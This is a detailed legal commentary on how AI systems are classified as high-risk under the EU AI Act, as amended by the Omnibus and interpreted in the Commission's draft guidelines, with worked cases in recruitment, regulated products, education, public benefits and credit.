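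| Clearly exclude every high-risk use throughout | Not high-risk | Provider | Probably no help at all |

The dispute has practical consequences in the middle row. BSA contends that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use modifies the system's purpose, which would make the customer responsible every time. Under paragraph 12, the purpose already included hiring, so the hotel group has not modified it and remains a deployer.

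Article 25(1)(c) sets no minimum for how much a customer has to do before it has "modified" a system's purpose, so the threshold is unclear. The hotel group wrote standing instructions, connected a mailbox and uses the results routinely, so if the vendor has excluded hiring, the group has fairly clearly modified the purpose. A manager who once pastes two CVs into the assistant and asks which is stronger is a harder case. Making the manager's employer draw up technical documentation for that would be absurd, but so would letting an employer avoid the rules by doing the same thing informally every day. According to CADE, CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on providers' responsibilities. The Commission has left the details to its planned guidelines on Article 25.

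The hotel group can't use a contract to keep the vendor responsible. The draft allows companies to allocate the obligations by contract when one of them puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, but it mentions no such option for a change of purpose. The hotel group could instead buy a screening tool from an integrator, such as a consultancy that builds the tool on top of the assistant and sells it under its own name. The consultancy would then be the provider, and the hotels would be deployers.

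A new provider needs information that only the original one has. The Act already required the original provider to cooperate, and the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), now spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations under Article 16
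- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For a screening tool, the second item might include evidence that the assistant marks down CVs with gaps in employment, and the third might be a way to run thousands of test CVs through a fixed version of the model. Without such help, the hotel group could do little more than describe its own instructions and test the outputs.

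Under the Omnibus, a vendor that has made clear that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system has no duty to cooperate with a customer that does so, or to hand over documents. One well-drafted exclusion can therefore keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, make the customer the provider and release the vendor from helping. This is partly reasonable, because a vendor shouldn't have to assist a use it has forbidden, and a customer in this position can buy a product made for recruitment. But it also gives vendors a strong incentive to write the exclusion, so customers have good reason to read the terms before they build anything.

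The exception is also badly drafted. It sets aside all of Article 25(2), including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider once someone else has taken over. Read literally, it would leave the vendor that did most to rule out high-risk uses as a provider of the hotel group's system. The legislators can hardly have meant this, since the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documents.

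### Several components as one system

The hotel group might later replace its single assistant with a chain of AI agents, programs that carry out linked steps with little supervision. One agent would extract facts from each CV, another would compare them with the job description, a third would write the shortlist and a fourth would book the interviews. The first and last agents, considered separately, would do clerical work.

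Under paragraph 75, a provider cannot classify each link in the chain separately. If several AI systems have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as a single system. A module that would qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption on its own loses it if the overall set-up influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The hotel group's extraction agent supplies the facts on which the shortlist depends, so it is part of the high-risk system.

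Without a rule like this, a company could split a ranking tool into ten harmless-looking pieces. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, welcomes the paragraph for preventing "artificial segmentation" and calls it particularly helpful for agentic systems, which spread their work over many modules.

The booking agent should qualify for the exemption. Under paragraph 76, procedural functions can still qualify if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence the case. Booking an interview comes after the choice of whom to interview and doesn't affect it. However, paragraph 90 denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Taken literally, this would make the booking agent high-risk merely because it is part of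 a larger system. The Commission probably intended only to restate paragraph 75, but the passage refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, so it needs correcting in any case.

BSA believes that, under the draft, a firm that sells only one part, such as the CV extractor, becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what a customer attaches to its product. It objects that the supplier neither controls nor sees what happens downstream. BSA argues that Article 25 makes the company that puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use solely responsible.

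Paragraph 75 doesn't really support BSA's fear. It classifies the combined system but doesn't specify who provides it. Under the Act's ordinary definition, the provider is whoever assembles the parts, or has them assembled, and puts the result into service under its own name. Here, that is the hotel group. But under paragraph 90, the component "will still be classified as high-risk", and a component with its own classification would seem to have its own responsible provider. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 78, under which a supplier classifies its product by its intended purpose before sale. A firm that sells a general document reader in March can't know that a hotel group will add a ranking agent in June.

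A supplier that markets its extractor as the first stage of an automated shortlisting system is in a weaker position, because it has itself described the high-risk purpose. The Commission could address both suppliers in the final guidelines by stating that a component takes on the larger system's purpose only if the component's provider intended it for such a system.

BSA also complains that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no reliable boundary and could extend to a company's entire business process. It has a point about "genuinely separable". A payroll program is clearly separable from a shortlist and a CV extractor clearly isn't, but a module that translates Polish applications into English is harder to classify. It doesn't evaluate applicants, but a clumsy translation could keep one from getting the job.

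Article 25(4), as amended, can apply to suppliers whose own products are not high-risk. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council exempted tools and components that their makers release to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. The developer of an openly downloadable language model could therefore need a written agreement with a hotel group that builds a high-risk system with the model, even if the two have had no previous contact.

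Unlike the duty in Article 25(2), this duty has no exception for vendors that have prohibited high-risk uses. A hotel group that the vendor had refused to help might try to rely on this duty by arguing that the assistant is now a component of its screening system. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to supply a component for such a system, and it could cancel the subscription.

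## Testing products and safety components

Once a provider has described its system, it can test it against Article 6, starting with the product route in Article 6(1). The system must be a product covered by an Annex I law, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Most smart home appliances don't meet both conditions, so they are not high-risk under this route.

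An AI system that picks the music in a lift isn't high-risk because it is not a safety component, even though the lift itself needs an independent check. An AI system that controls a heater may well be a safety component, but it isn't high-risk by this route if the law lets the heater's maker check its own work. The classification draft explains that the second condition, the need for an independent check, relies on a judgement legislators have already made. Product laws require independent checks for goods that are complex or more dangerous, and the AI Act uses that distinction without changing it.

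### Products that an Annex I law covers

Annex I lists laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, boats, radio equipment, pressure vessels, gas appliances, medical devices, machinery, cars and aircraft. A company has to check whether its product falls within the scope of one of these laws. If it doesn't, the AI can't be classified as high-risk through the product route, however dangerous it may be. Annex I's coverage can expand only if legislators add a law to the list or widen one already on it.

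An AI system can be high-risk whether the product is sold to businesses or consumers. Under paragraph 22, it can also be high-risk whether it is built into the product or supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. A lift company that sends a new AI door controller to its lifts as an update therefore has to classify the controller.

The two sections of Annex I have different consequences for a system once it is classified as high-risk. Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system in one of these products must meet the AI Act's own requirements, such as those on data quality, logging and human oversight, as part of the ordinary product assessment.

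Section B covers vehicles, trains, aircraft, ships' equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. A system in one of these products can still be high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts it from nearly all of the Act. The manufacturer must meet the Act's requirements only when the EU writes them into the sector's own law.

### Product or component

Under paragraph 30, an AI system is itself the product if it is sold independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under an Annex I law. Diagnostic software is one example. The Machinery Regulation also treats some software as a product in its own right. The provider of such a system can skip the safety-component test and move on to whether the system needs a third-party conformity assessment.

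Any other system has to be a safety component. Several product laws define that term themselves, but the Commission says in paragraph 33 that only the AI Act's definition counts here.

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. The original Act didn't explain "safety function", which the European Union's legislators say, in recital 7 of the Omnibus, risked making too many systems high-risk. They therefore specified that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a summary on the AI Act Service Desk, quotes the definition without this addition, so it is safer to take the wording from the Omnibus.

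### Safety functions and dangerous failures

The Commission's examples of systems with a safety function include a camera system that detects a person near a robot and stops it, a monitor that shuts down equipment when gas builds up, and a system that keeps a train within its speed limit. Two less obvious examples are predictive maintenance software, if it looks for wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone, and AI that supervises another safety system.

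Functions that serve performance, efficiency, comfort, automation or convenience are not safety functions in themselves. Quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function either. The Commission gives the examples of AI that checks bills or monitors service quality.

A provider has a good deal of control over this first test, because it decides what its system is for. It has much less control over the second, where the evidence is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's commentary, points out that the failure test catches systems that seem at first to have nothing to do with safety. The draft has several:

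- a lift system that times the doors for efficiency, but could injure a passenger
- lane assistance that a carmaker sells as a comfort feature, but that could steer into another car
- a crop sprayer that uses AI to save chemicals, but could miss a person standing nearby

The Commission's best example is a household gas appliance. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function. But the system is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI error could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. If the AI only learns when the family is at home and adjusts the heating schedule, an error would at worst lead to a cold house or a higher bill, so the system is not a safety component.

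The draft uses "failure" broadly, to include false alarms, missed detections, late responses and performance that drifts over time. AI that protects a product from hackers can also count as a safety component if its failure would put people at risk. A purely theoretical danger is not enough, and financial loss, inconvenience and damage to a company's reputation don't count as endangerment.

The Commission is surely right that AI recommending music in a connected toy is not a safety component, but it gives no example of a toy that holds conversations with a child. Such a toy could conceivably harm a child's health, since harm to health includes psychological trauma serious enough to affect a person's ability to do ordinary tasks. The Commission should explain in the final guidelines how to assess these toys.

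### What the new exclusion removes

The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it serves only "non-safety related aspects" of helping users, improving performance or efficiency, automating tasks, adding convenience or controlling quality. Under Article 6(1b), such a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

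The new paragraphs don't change the outcome for the gas appliance. 6(1a) excludes the combustion optimiser from the class, but 6(1b) includes it again because its failure could poison someone. The heating scheduler remains excluded, but it was never a safety component under the old definition either, because it had no safety purpose and its failure would not be dangerous. For most products, 6(1a) seems to offer reassurance more than a real exemption. A provider can cite it to an authority that assumes everything inside a regulated product must be high-risk, but must still analyse failures as before.

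In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, a note from the law firm A&L Goodbody, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) call the draft's product route "deliberately narrow". That is fair for the route as a whole, since a system must meet both conditions, but the failure test is broad.

The new paragraphs may change the outcome where only property is at risk. Article 3(14) covers dangers to property, but 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI system optimises the operation of a pressure tank in a sealed building where nobody works, and an error could burst the tank without hurting anyone. The system meets the failure test in Article 3(14). If 6(1a) nevertheless excludes it, 6(1b) does not reverse the exclusion.

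One reply is that 6(1a) covers only "non-safety related" functions, and running a tank that might burst is a safety-related function. Recital 7 supports this reply, because it describes the definition's purpose as catching AI that could harm persons or property. The omission of property from 6(1b) looks more like loose drafting than a decision to leave property unprotected. The draft counts property throughout and doesn't discuss the difference. A manufacturer could still rely on the omission, so the Commission should address it.

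The wording also differs in that paragraph 38 of the draft counts a system as a safety component if its failure "could" endanger people or property, while 6(1b) requires that it "would". This matters when a product has a second safeguard. If a gas boiler has a mechanical valve that cuts the supply whenever the flame burns badly, an error by the AI optimiser should leave the house cold rather than produce carbon monoxide. Under the wording of 6(1b), that optimiser is probably not a safety component. The gas example in the draft supports the same conclusion, since it depends on how the maker designed the product.

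But neither the Act nor the draft explains how reliable the second safeguard has to be. Engineers often build products this way, so an answer would help more manufacturers than another example about music. It would also encourage them to fit a safeguard that doesn't depend on AI.

### When a product needs an outside check

In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. The procedures in EU product laws mostly come from a standard set of modules, labelled A to H. Module A is for simple products that pose little risk, and the manufacturer checks its own design and production. Nearly all the other modules involve a notified body, which may examine the design, the production or both. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

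Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, calls this condition "often misunderstood". It is difficult to apply because some laws give the manufacturer a choice. Under the rules for certain toys, machines and radio equipment, a manufacturer may use module A, which involves no outside check, if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. In ordinary English, an outside check is not "required" for a product that can lawfully be sold without one.

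The Commission nevertheless counts these products as meeting the condition. It argues in paragraphs 57 and 58 that the legislators wanted extra scrutiny for them, and that mandatory standards are another way to provide it. If classification depended on the manufacturer's choice of procedure, the manufacturer could choose whether its AI was high-risk. The recitals of the EU's new Toys Safety Regulation say the same about toys.

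The Commission has the better argument. Article 43(3) of the AI Act sets conditions for manufacturers of high-risk products who choose to check their own work. If having that choice kept a product out of the high-risk class, those conditions would never apply.

### Why classification does not force an outside check

Manufacturers also had the opposite worry, that if a toy is high-risk because the law treats it as needing a third-party assessment, its maker might have to hire a notified body even though toy law lets it do without one. The legislators reject this reading in recital 20 of the Omnibus, and the amended Article 43(3) confirms that classification doesn't affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure.

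The manufacturer of a Section A product may check its own work only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The only standard available so far, on quality management, doesn't cover those requirements, so at present no manufacturer could meet the condition.

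If the standards are still missing when the product rules start in August 2028, a toymaker that has always certified its own toys will need a notified body for any toy with a high-risk AI system. Under the same article, a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment "only because" its product includes high-risk AI. That probably would not exempt the toymaker, which would need the assessment because the standards were missing, not because of the classification.

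### Machinery and the dispute over medical devices

Recital 42 explains that the legislators moved machinery to Section B because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. To keep the level of protection consistent, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

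The duties of deployers are not on that list. The AI Act will therefore not require a factory that runs a high-risk robot to assign a competent person to oversee it, although it will require this of a hospital using a high-risk diagnostic tool. Workplace safety law still applies to the factory. The gap would be larger if the Commission missed the August 2028 deadline, because the robot's AI would then be classified as high-risk but subject to no AI-specific requirements.

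Article 2(2) applies Article 6(1) to Section B products but doesn't mention the new Articles 6(1a) to (1c). These new paragraphs explain how to read Article 6(1), so they should apply wherever it does. A literal reading of Article 2(2) would deny machine builders the exclusion for optimisation and convenience, which can't be what the legislators meant. Article 2(2) doesn't mention the definitions in Article 3 either, and Article 6(1) is unworkable without them.

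Medical device manufacturers also wanted to be exempt from the AI Act's direct requirements. According to MedTech Europe, their trade association, Parliament supported putting all the AI requirements into sector law, which would have given companies a single path to compliance. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and it prevailed. Health Action International opposed Parliament's plan in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper from March. It warned that AI medical devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. The two organisations disagreed about which section devices belong in, not about the narrower definition of a safety component, which matters less to them because a lot of medical AI is itself the device.

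The dispute continues, and its main forum will probably be the revision of the EU's device laws, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an update on the May deal by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission proposed that revision in December 2025. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, explains that the proposal would move medical devices to Section B and let the Commission add AI requirements later. Parliament's health committee has approved changes that largely keep the proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

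Health Action International's objection is stronger against this proposal than it would be against the change for machinery. The Commission must write the requirements for machinery, and they must apply by a set date, whereas it would be allowed but not required to write them for medical devices and might never do so.

### The draft beside the amended Act

Parts of the draft already match the final law, and others need rewriting.

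| Paragraph | What the draft says | Compared with the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| 35, 37 | A safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose | Matches Article 3(14) |
| 42 | Optimisation and convenience are not safety functions, but a dangerous failure can still make the system a safety component | Matches Articles 6(1a) and (1b) |
| 57 | The choice of assessment procedure does not change the classification | Matches Article 43(3) |
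| 15 | Section A contains the laws based on the EU's common model for product rules, the New Legislative Framework | Out of date, because machinery follows that model and is now in Section B |
| 25 | Radio risks fall outside the concept of a safety component | Article 6(1c) deals with them under the third-party condition instead |
| 38 | A failure that "could" endanger people or property is enough | Article 6(1b) says "would" and leaves out property |
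| 58 | Outside checks count if they protect health, safety or the environment | Under Article 6(1c), checks required solely for risks other than health and safety do not count |
| 60 | Lists the few articles that apply to Section B products | Leaves out Articles 60a, 110 and 111 |

The error in paragraph 25 can change the result for a real product, as the second case below shows.

### Three products

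**Diagnostic software.** A company sells software that reads heart recordings and flags irregular rhythms for a doctor. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is listed in Section A, covers it. The software is sold separately and has its own medical purpose, so it is the product itself rather than a safety component. Calling it an assistant for cardiologists doesn't change this, because Article 6(1a) only limits what counts as a safety component.

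The remaining condition is the outside check, which depends on the software's risk class under device law. Software that informs a diagnosis usually falls into a class that needs a notified body. If this software does, it is high-risk and must meet all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, except where the Commission limits them because device law already gives equal protection. Official guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which Hogan Lovells summarises, uses the same two conditions and adds that being high-risk under the AI Act doesn't push a device into a higher medical class. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide for device makers, concludes that most AI devices needing a notified body are high-risk. If the software were in a class that its maker could certify alone, it would not be high-risk by the product route.

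Suppose an electric oven has a camera, a wireless connection and an AI system that adjusts the heat. The Radio Equipment Directive is the only Annex I law that covers the oven, which needs an outside check solely because of possible radio interference. The AI is there for convenience, but it is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if it can leave the heat on and start a fire.

The oven is still not high-risk. The directive lets the manufacturer check electrical safety itself, even without harmonised standards. Under Article 6(1c), an outside check doesn't satisfy the third-party condition if the product needs it solely for risks other than health and safety. The oven would be high-risk if the interference could itself hurt someone, for example by disrupting a pacemaker.

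Under paragraph 25 of the draft, the same oven would probably be high-risk. The Commission excludes radio risks there only when deciding what counts as a safety component, and this AI counts because of the fire risk. The oven also needs an outside check, and the Commission does not disregard the reason for that check in that paragraph. But the Act is clear enough to settle the matter in the manufacturer's favour. This result is a little odd, because an AI system that can start a fire avoids high-risk classification due to a judgement about electrical safety that legislators made in 2014, when few ovens had cameras.

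A robot arm welds car doors, and an AI vision system stops it when a worker comes too close. This is almost exactly the Commission's own example of a safety function, so the vision system is a safety component. The Machinery Regulation covers the robot. The vision system is high-risk if that regulation lists it, or the robot, among the machinery that needs a notified body or, as an alternative, mandatory standards. In that case, its maker will find the detailed AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, not in the AI Act. If neither is listed, the system isn't high-risk by the product route.

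The robot may have a second AI system that plans the order of the welds to save time. Because its purpose is optimisation, the manufacturer has to consider what happens when it goes wrong. The planner is not a safety component if a bad plan only slows production. If a bad plan could swing the arm into a worker, the classification may depend on whether the vision system would reliably stop the arm first. A manufacturer that relies on the vision system to show that the planner is not a safety component should test the two systems together and keep the results, because an authority will want more than a statement that the planner is meant to save time.

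## Testing uses in hiring, education and essential services

Most software for recruiters, schools and banks falls outside product-safety law, so its provider can usually skip the product route and start with Annex III. The provider finds the area its system belongs to, looks for the exact use within that area, and compares that use with the intended purpose described in the provider's own documents.

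The second step rules out many systems because the European Commission, in paragraph 65 of the classification draft, treats the list of uses as exhaustive. A tool that matches office workers with free desks belongs to the employment area, but Annex III doesn't list desk allocation, so the tool is not high-risk by this route. The annex also doesn't list software that predicts how long patients will take to heal so that a hospital can plan its beds.

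A provider whose system falls outside one area should still check the others. For example, the Commission says a system that monitors school corridors for bullying falls outside the education uses but could be high-risk under biometrics if it identifies people remotely.

For some uses, the third step adds a condition about who uses the system or whom it evaluates. This condition causes much of the difficulty in credit.

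### Why a human decision-maker does not change the class

Vendors often present personnel software as "assistive", and DLA Piper reports that many organisations struggle to tell whether such tools are high-risk. Under paragraph 70, having a person take the final decision does not change a system's classification. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, and that Article 14 of the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight also took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could avoid the Act's other requirements for that class, such as testing the data for bias, by adding a reviewer.

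The high-risk classification also covers tools that only advise, which must meet the same requirements as tools that reject people automatically. That seems heavy-handed for an employer who reads every application and treats the software's score as a second opinion, but a human's formal role is a poor guide to who really decides. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker is supposed to review the files, but the employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before the caseworker opens their files.

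The Article 6(3) exemption addresses part of the objection. Under paragraph 71, a provider can point to human involvement as evidence that its system performs only a minor task, such as preparing a file or polishing finished work. A tool that finds the relevant regulation for a benefits officer may therefore be exempt. The exemption does little for software that gives advice on individual cases, and a tool that recommends refusing a claim can't qualify, however careful the officer is.

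AFME, the trade association for Europe's large banks, asks in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-risk AI* (2026) for examples of human review that would show that an AI system does not materially influence the decision. The request is reasonable because paragraph 71 contains no such examples.

The principle is also less absolute than paragraph 70 suggests. Annex III lists systems that "make decisions" about pay, promotion or dismissal. Software that only advises a manager doesn't make decisions in the ordinary sense, but the European Commission includes it in paragraph 258 if the manager "significantly relies" on its output. Human involvement therefore matters for these uses, and the provider has to predict before the first sale how much its customers' managers will rely on the product.

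### Hiring and managing workers

Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment and the management of people at work, including freelancers and platform workers. The Commission therefore treats a tool as high-risk if an online marketplace uses it to rank self-employed service providers for consumers. Such a ranking can determine whether a plumber earns a living, even though a householder choosing a plumber is not recruiting in the usual sense.

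Recruitment includes steps taken before anyone applies, so a tool that searches social media and CV databases for promising candidates is high-risk. So is one that selects the audience for a job advertisement by age or educational background, since people who never see a vacancy can't apply for it. An advertisement placed on a website because of the site's content falls outside the high-risk use, because anyone who visits can see it. General publicity about the company as a good employer is also outside it, if it isn't for an actual vacancy.

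The Commission reads "analyse and filter" and "evaluate candidates" broadly. Analysis counts as filtering if it affects who reaches the next stage, and an evaluation counts if it appreciably influences the outcome, even without deciding it. Like the CV-tailoring tool mentioned earlier, software that ranks vacancies only for a jobseeker's own use is not high-risk. But an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, because caseworkers rely on it to decide where to refer each person.

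A small change in what a system does can change its classification. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the AI only turns them into a job description, the Commission would exempt the system. If the AI chooses the qualifications, the system is high-risk because it helps determine who can apply.

After hiring, the listed uses are making decisions about terms, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks, and monitoring workers. Terms include pay, working hours and leave, so a ride-hailing system that lowers a driver's pay rate after poor passenger ratings is high-risk. Choosing when a worker takes lunch within a fixed shift is too minor to count, as long as the break stays the same length.

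Dismissal includes a decision not to renew a contract and anything that has the same effect. The Commission's example is a tutoring platform that suspends teachers for a month if their rating stays below four out of five for three weeks, and permanently closes their accounts if the low ratings continue. A system that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end can qualify for the exemption.

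Task allocation is a listed use only if it depends on behaviour or personal traits. For example, a law firm's system that distributes cases by how quickly associates answer emails is high-risk. A system that assigns warehouse work by availability and possession of a forklift permit is not high-risk, and one that allocates deliveries by distance generally should not be either. The Commission adds that a neutral criterion must not serve as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

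Whether a monitoring system is high-risk depends largely on who sees the results. A system that rates couriers by deliveries per hour is high-risk, but one that compares a salesperson's results with the company average and shows them only to that salesperson is not. A system that spots parcels off their route and alerts the employee in charge is also not high-risk. The last two systems would need a fresh assessment if the employer started using the data to judge staff.

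For systems used on workers, the Commission reads the Act's phrase "monitor and evaluate" as "monitor or evaluate". It also reads "and" as "or" for filtering job applications and for pricing insurance. But for exams, where the Act lists "monitoring and detecting" cheating, it says a system must do both to be covered. Each reading may be right in its context, but the Commission doesn't explain the difference. An employer whose system records what workers do without assessing them could ask a court to take "and" literally.

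### A ranking of 400 applications

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. Its software compares each CV with the job description, gives it a score out of 100 and shows a recruiter the top 20. The recruiter can, but doesn't have to, open the other 380 before choosing whom to interview.

The software falls under the employment area, and point 4(a) lists both of its functions, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Its vendor sells it for drawing up shortlists, so the intended purpose matches the listed use. The European Commission describes nearly the same product on its AI Act Service Desk. That tool gives recruiters results such as "top 5 candidates". The Commission classifies it as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override it.

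The exemption doesn't apply. Scoring people is more than a narrow procedural task, and recommending 20 of them is more than a preparatory one. Predicting someone's job performance from personal data is also profiling, which rules out the exemption altogether.

The employer might respond by requiring the recruiter to read all 400 applications. That would protect applicants better and probably help the employer meet its oversight duties, but the software would still be intended to rank people, so it would still be high-risk.

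Changing the software's task has more effect. The Commission would exempt software that only copies qualifications and employment dates from the CVs into a database, which the recruiter then searches for Spanish speakers. But it classifies a sourcing tool as high-risk when recruiters enter criteria such as skills and years of experience and the tool returns a shortlist of matching profiles. The two can feel like the same activity to a recruiter.

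The best way to reconcile the two examples is to ask whether the recruiter or the software assesses the match. The recruiter does if the search returns every CV that mentions Spanish, in order of arrival, but if it puts the "most relevant" CVs first, the software is again ranking applicants. Many modern search functions sort by relevance, so a vendor relying on the database example should check how its product orders the results.

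The software might instead check a fixed requirement. The Commission exempts a system that looks up applicants in a bar association's register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", with staff following up any problem. AFME wants a general rule that distinguishes identifying an unmet objective requirement from scoring suitability. That rule works for a licence that the law requires, but less well for "five years' relevant experience", because the software would have to judge what is relevant.

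### Admission, grades and exams

If the 400 applications were for places on a university course, point 3 of Annex III would apply and the ranking would again be high-risk. Point 3 lists four uses, all in educational or vocational training institutions, which the European Commission takes to include private schools, online teaching and adult education. For each use, the Commission gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

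| Listed use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Software that evaluates applications and transcripts; a system that assigns pupils to public schools | A chatbot that answers general questions about entry requirements; a platform that suggests degree courses to school pupils |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | A system that proposes grades for exams; a learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide final grades | A language app that people use by choice and that leads to no certificate; a pronunciation trainer that plays no part in grading |
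| Level of education | A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes; a system that recommends placements for pupils with special needs | Course suggestions for the student's own use; an analysis of national trends |
| Monitoring tests | Online exam software that tracks faces and keystrokes; cameras that detect forbidden devices in an exam hall | A plagiarism check on homework; behaviour monitoring in the cafeteria |

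For learning outcomes, the Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives feedback during learning. Only summative evaluation is high-risk, but it includes intermediate grades that count towards the final one. A maths program that gives pupils easier exercises after a bad week is therefore not high-risk, unless its maker also offers the weekly scores to teachers for use in end-of-year grades.

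This is sensible policy, because otherwise a large share of classroom software would be high-risk, but it fits the Act less well. Point 3(b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and using a pupil's last exercise to choose the next one looks very much like steering. The Commission leaves those words out of its summary of the use, but a court might apply them, so makers of adaptive teaching software have less protection here than the draft suggests.

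The limit on exam monitoring comes from the Act itself, which mentions only behaviour "during tests". Software that detects copying in an exam is therefore high-risk, while software that detects plagiarism in a dissertation is not, although a false positive from either could lead to a student losing their degree.

The draft guidelines probably shouldn't include the "grade calculator" among their education examples. The Commission exempts this tool, which works out a weighted average of a student's marks. AFME argues that it infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system and needs no exemption. That is right, at least if the calculator does only what the Commission describes, and the example could mislead schools into assessing their spreadsheets under the AI Act.

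### Public benefits and emergency calls

Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. These benefits and services include unemployment benefit, social housing, childcare and healthcare. The point also covers the system of a private company that assesses claims under contract for a city, because the company is acting on the authority's behalf.

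The European Commission classifies a system as high-risk if it recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, or if it decides which elderly people get scarce home-care hours first. A system that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud is also high-risk, even though an official investigates each flagged claim, because a flag can delay or stop the payment. The high-risk category for public benefits and services does not cover software that only sends an application to the right office, or software that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement.

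A chatbot is high-risk if a benefits officer uses it to find out how the law applies to a particular person's claim, because its answer shapes the decision. A chatbot used to look up the claimant's age also falls within the listed use, but the Commission exempts it because it only retrieves a fact.

The use doesn't cover tax relief because the Commission doesn't consider it a benefit "as such". According to CADE, CDT Europe wants the final text to include systems that administer tax credits where these affect access to social support. CDT Europe's position is stronger, because a low-income family that loses a tax credit by mistake is no better off than one that loses a cash benefit of the same size.

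Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or prioritise their dispatch. A system that sorts waiting calls to Europe's 112 number by urgency is high-risk. So is an assistant that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, even though the call-taker still decides. A tool that transcribes a caller's words and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate the call. That distinction will be hard to maintain if the tool highlights "not breathing" in red. Flood forecasting also falls outside point 5(d), unless the system is specifically meant to decide when or where to send responders.

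The same point covers emergency patient triage, which decides whom to treat first. Paragraph 330 of the draft needs editing because it lists AI systems that "dispatch emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which makes no sense. The examples are clearer, and include software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department.

### Credit: which loans and which borrowers

Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score as a representation of it, which can be a number, a ranking or a label. A system that does either is covered, so a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if the agency never lends and only passes its scores to banks, landlords or phone companies.

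The Commission then limits the use to essential private services, following the heading of point 5. It treats mortgages, ordinary loans, overdrafts and higher credit card limits as essential, along with housing, electricity and telecommunications, but excludes premium credit cards, travel loans and borrowing to trade securities. DLA Piper notes that some may think including mortgages and general consumer lending is too broad. Leaving them out would be odd, though, since many people buy their homes with a mortgage.

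The limit may not help many lenders. A system that scores applicants for both essential and non-essential products is high-risk. To avoid this classification, the provider has to prove to the authority that its system is solely for non-essential products. A bank that uses the same model for travel loans and car loans can't prove this.

The credit-scoring use covers only the evaluation of natural persons, so a system that analyses company balance sheets falls outside it. The draft is confusing about small businesses. Paragraph 73 says sole traders are natural persons even in their commercial activity, but in the example directly below it, the Commission concludes that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A sole trader's business has no separate legal existence, so the owner owes the money and may lose a house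 over it. The example makes the answer depend on which data the system uses rather than on who is evaluated.

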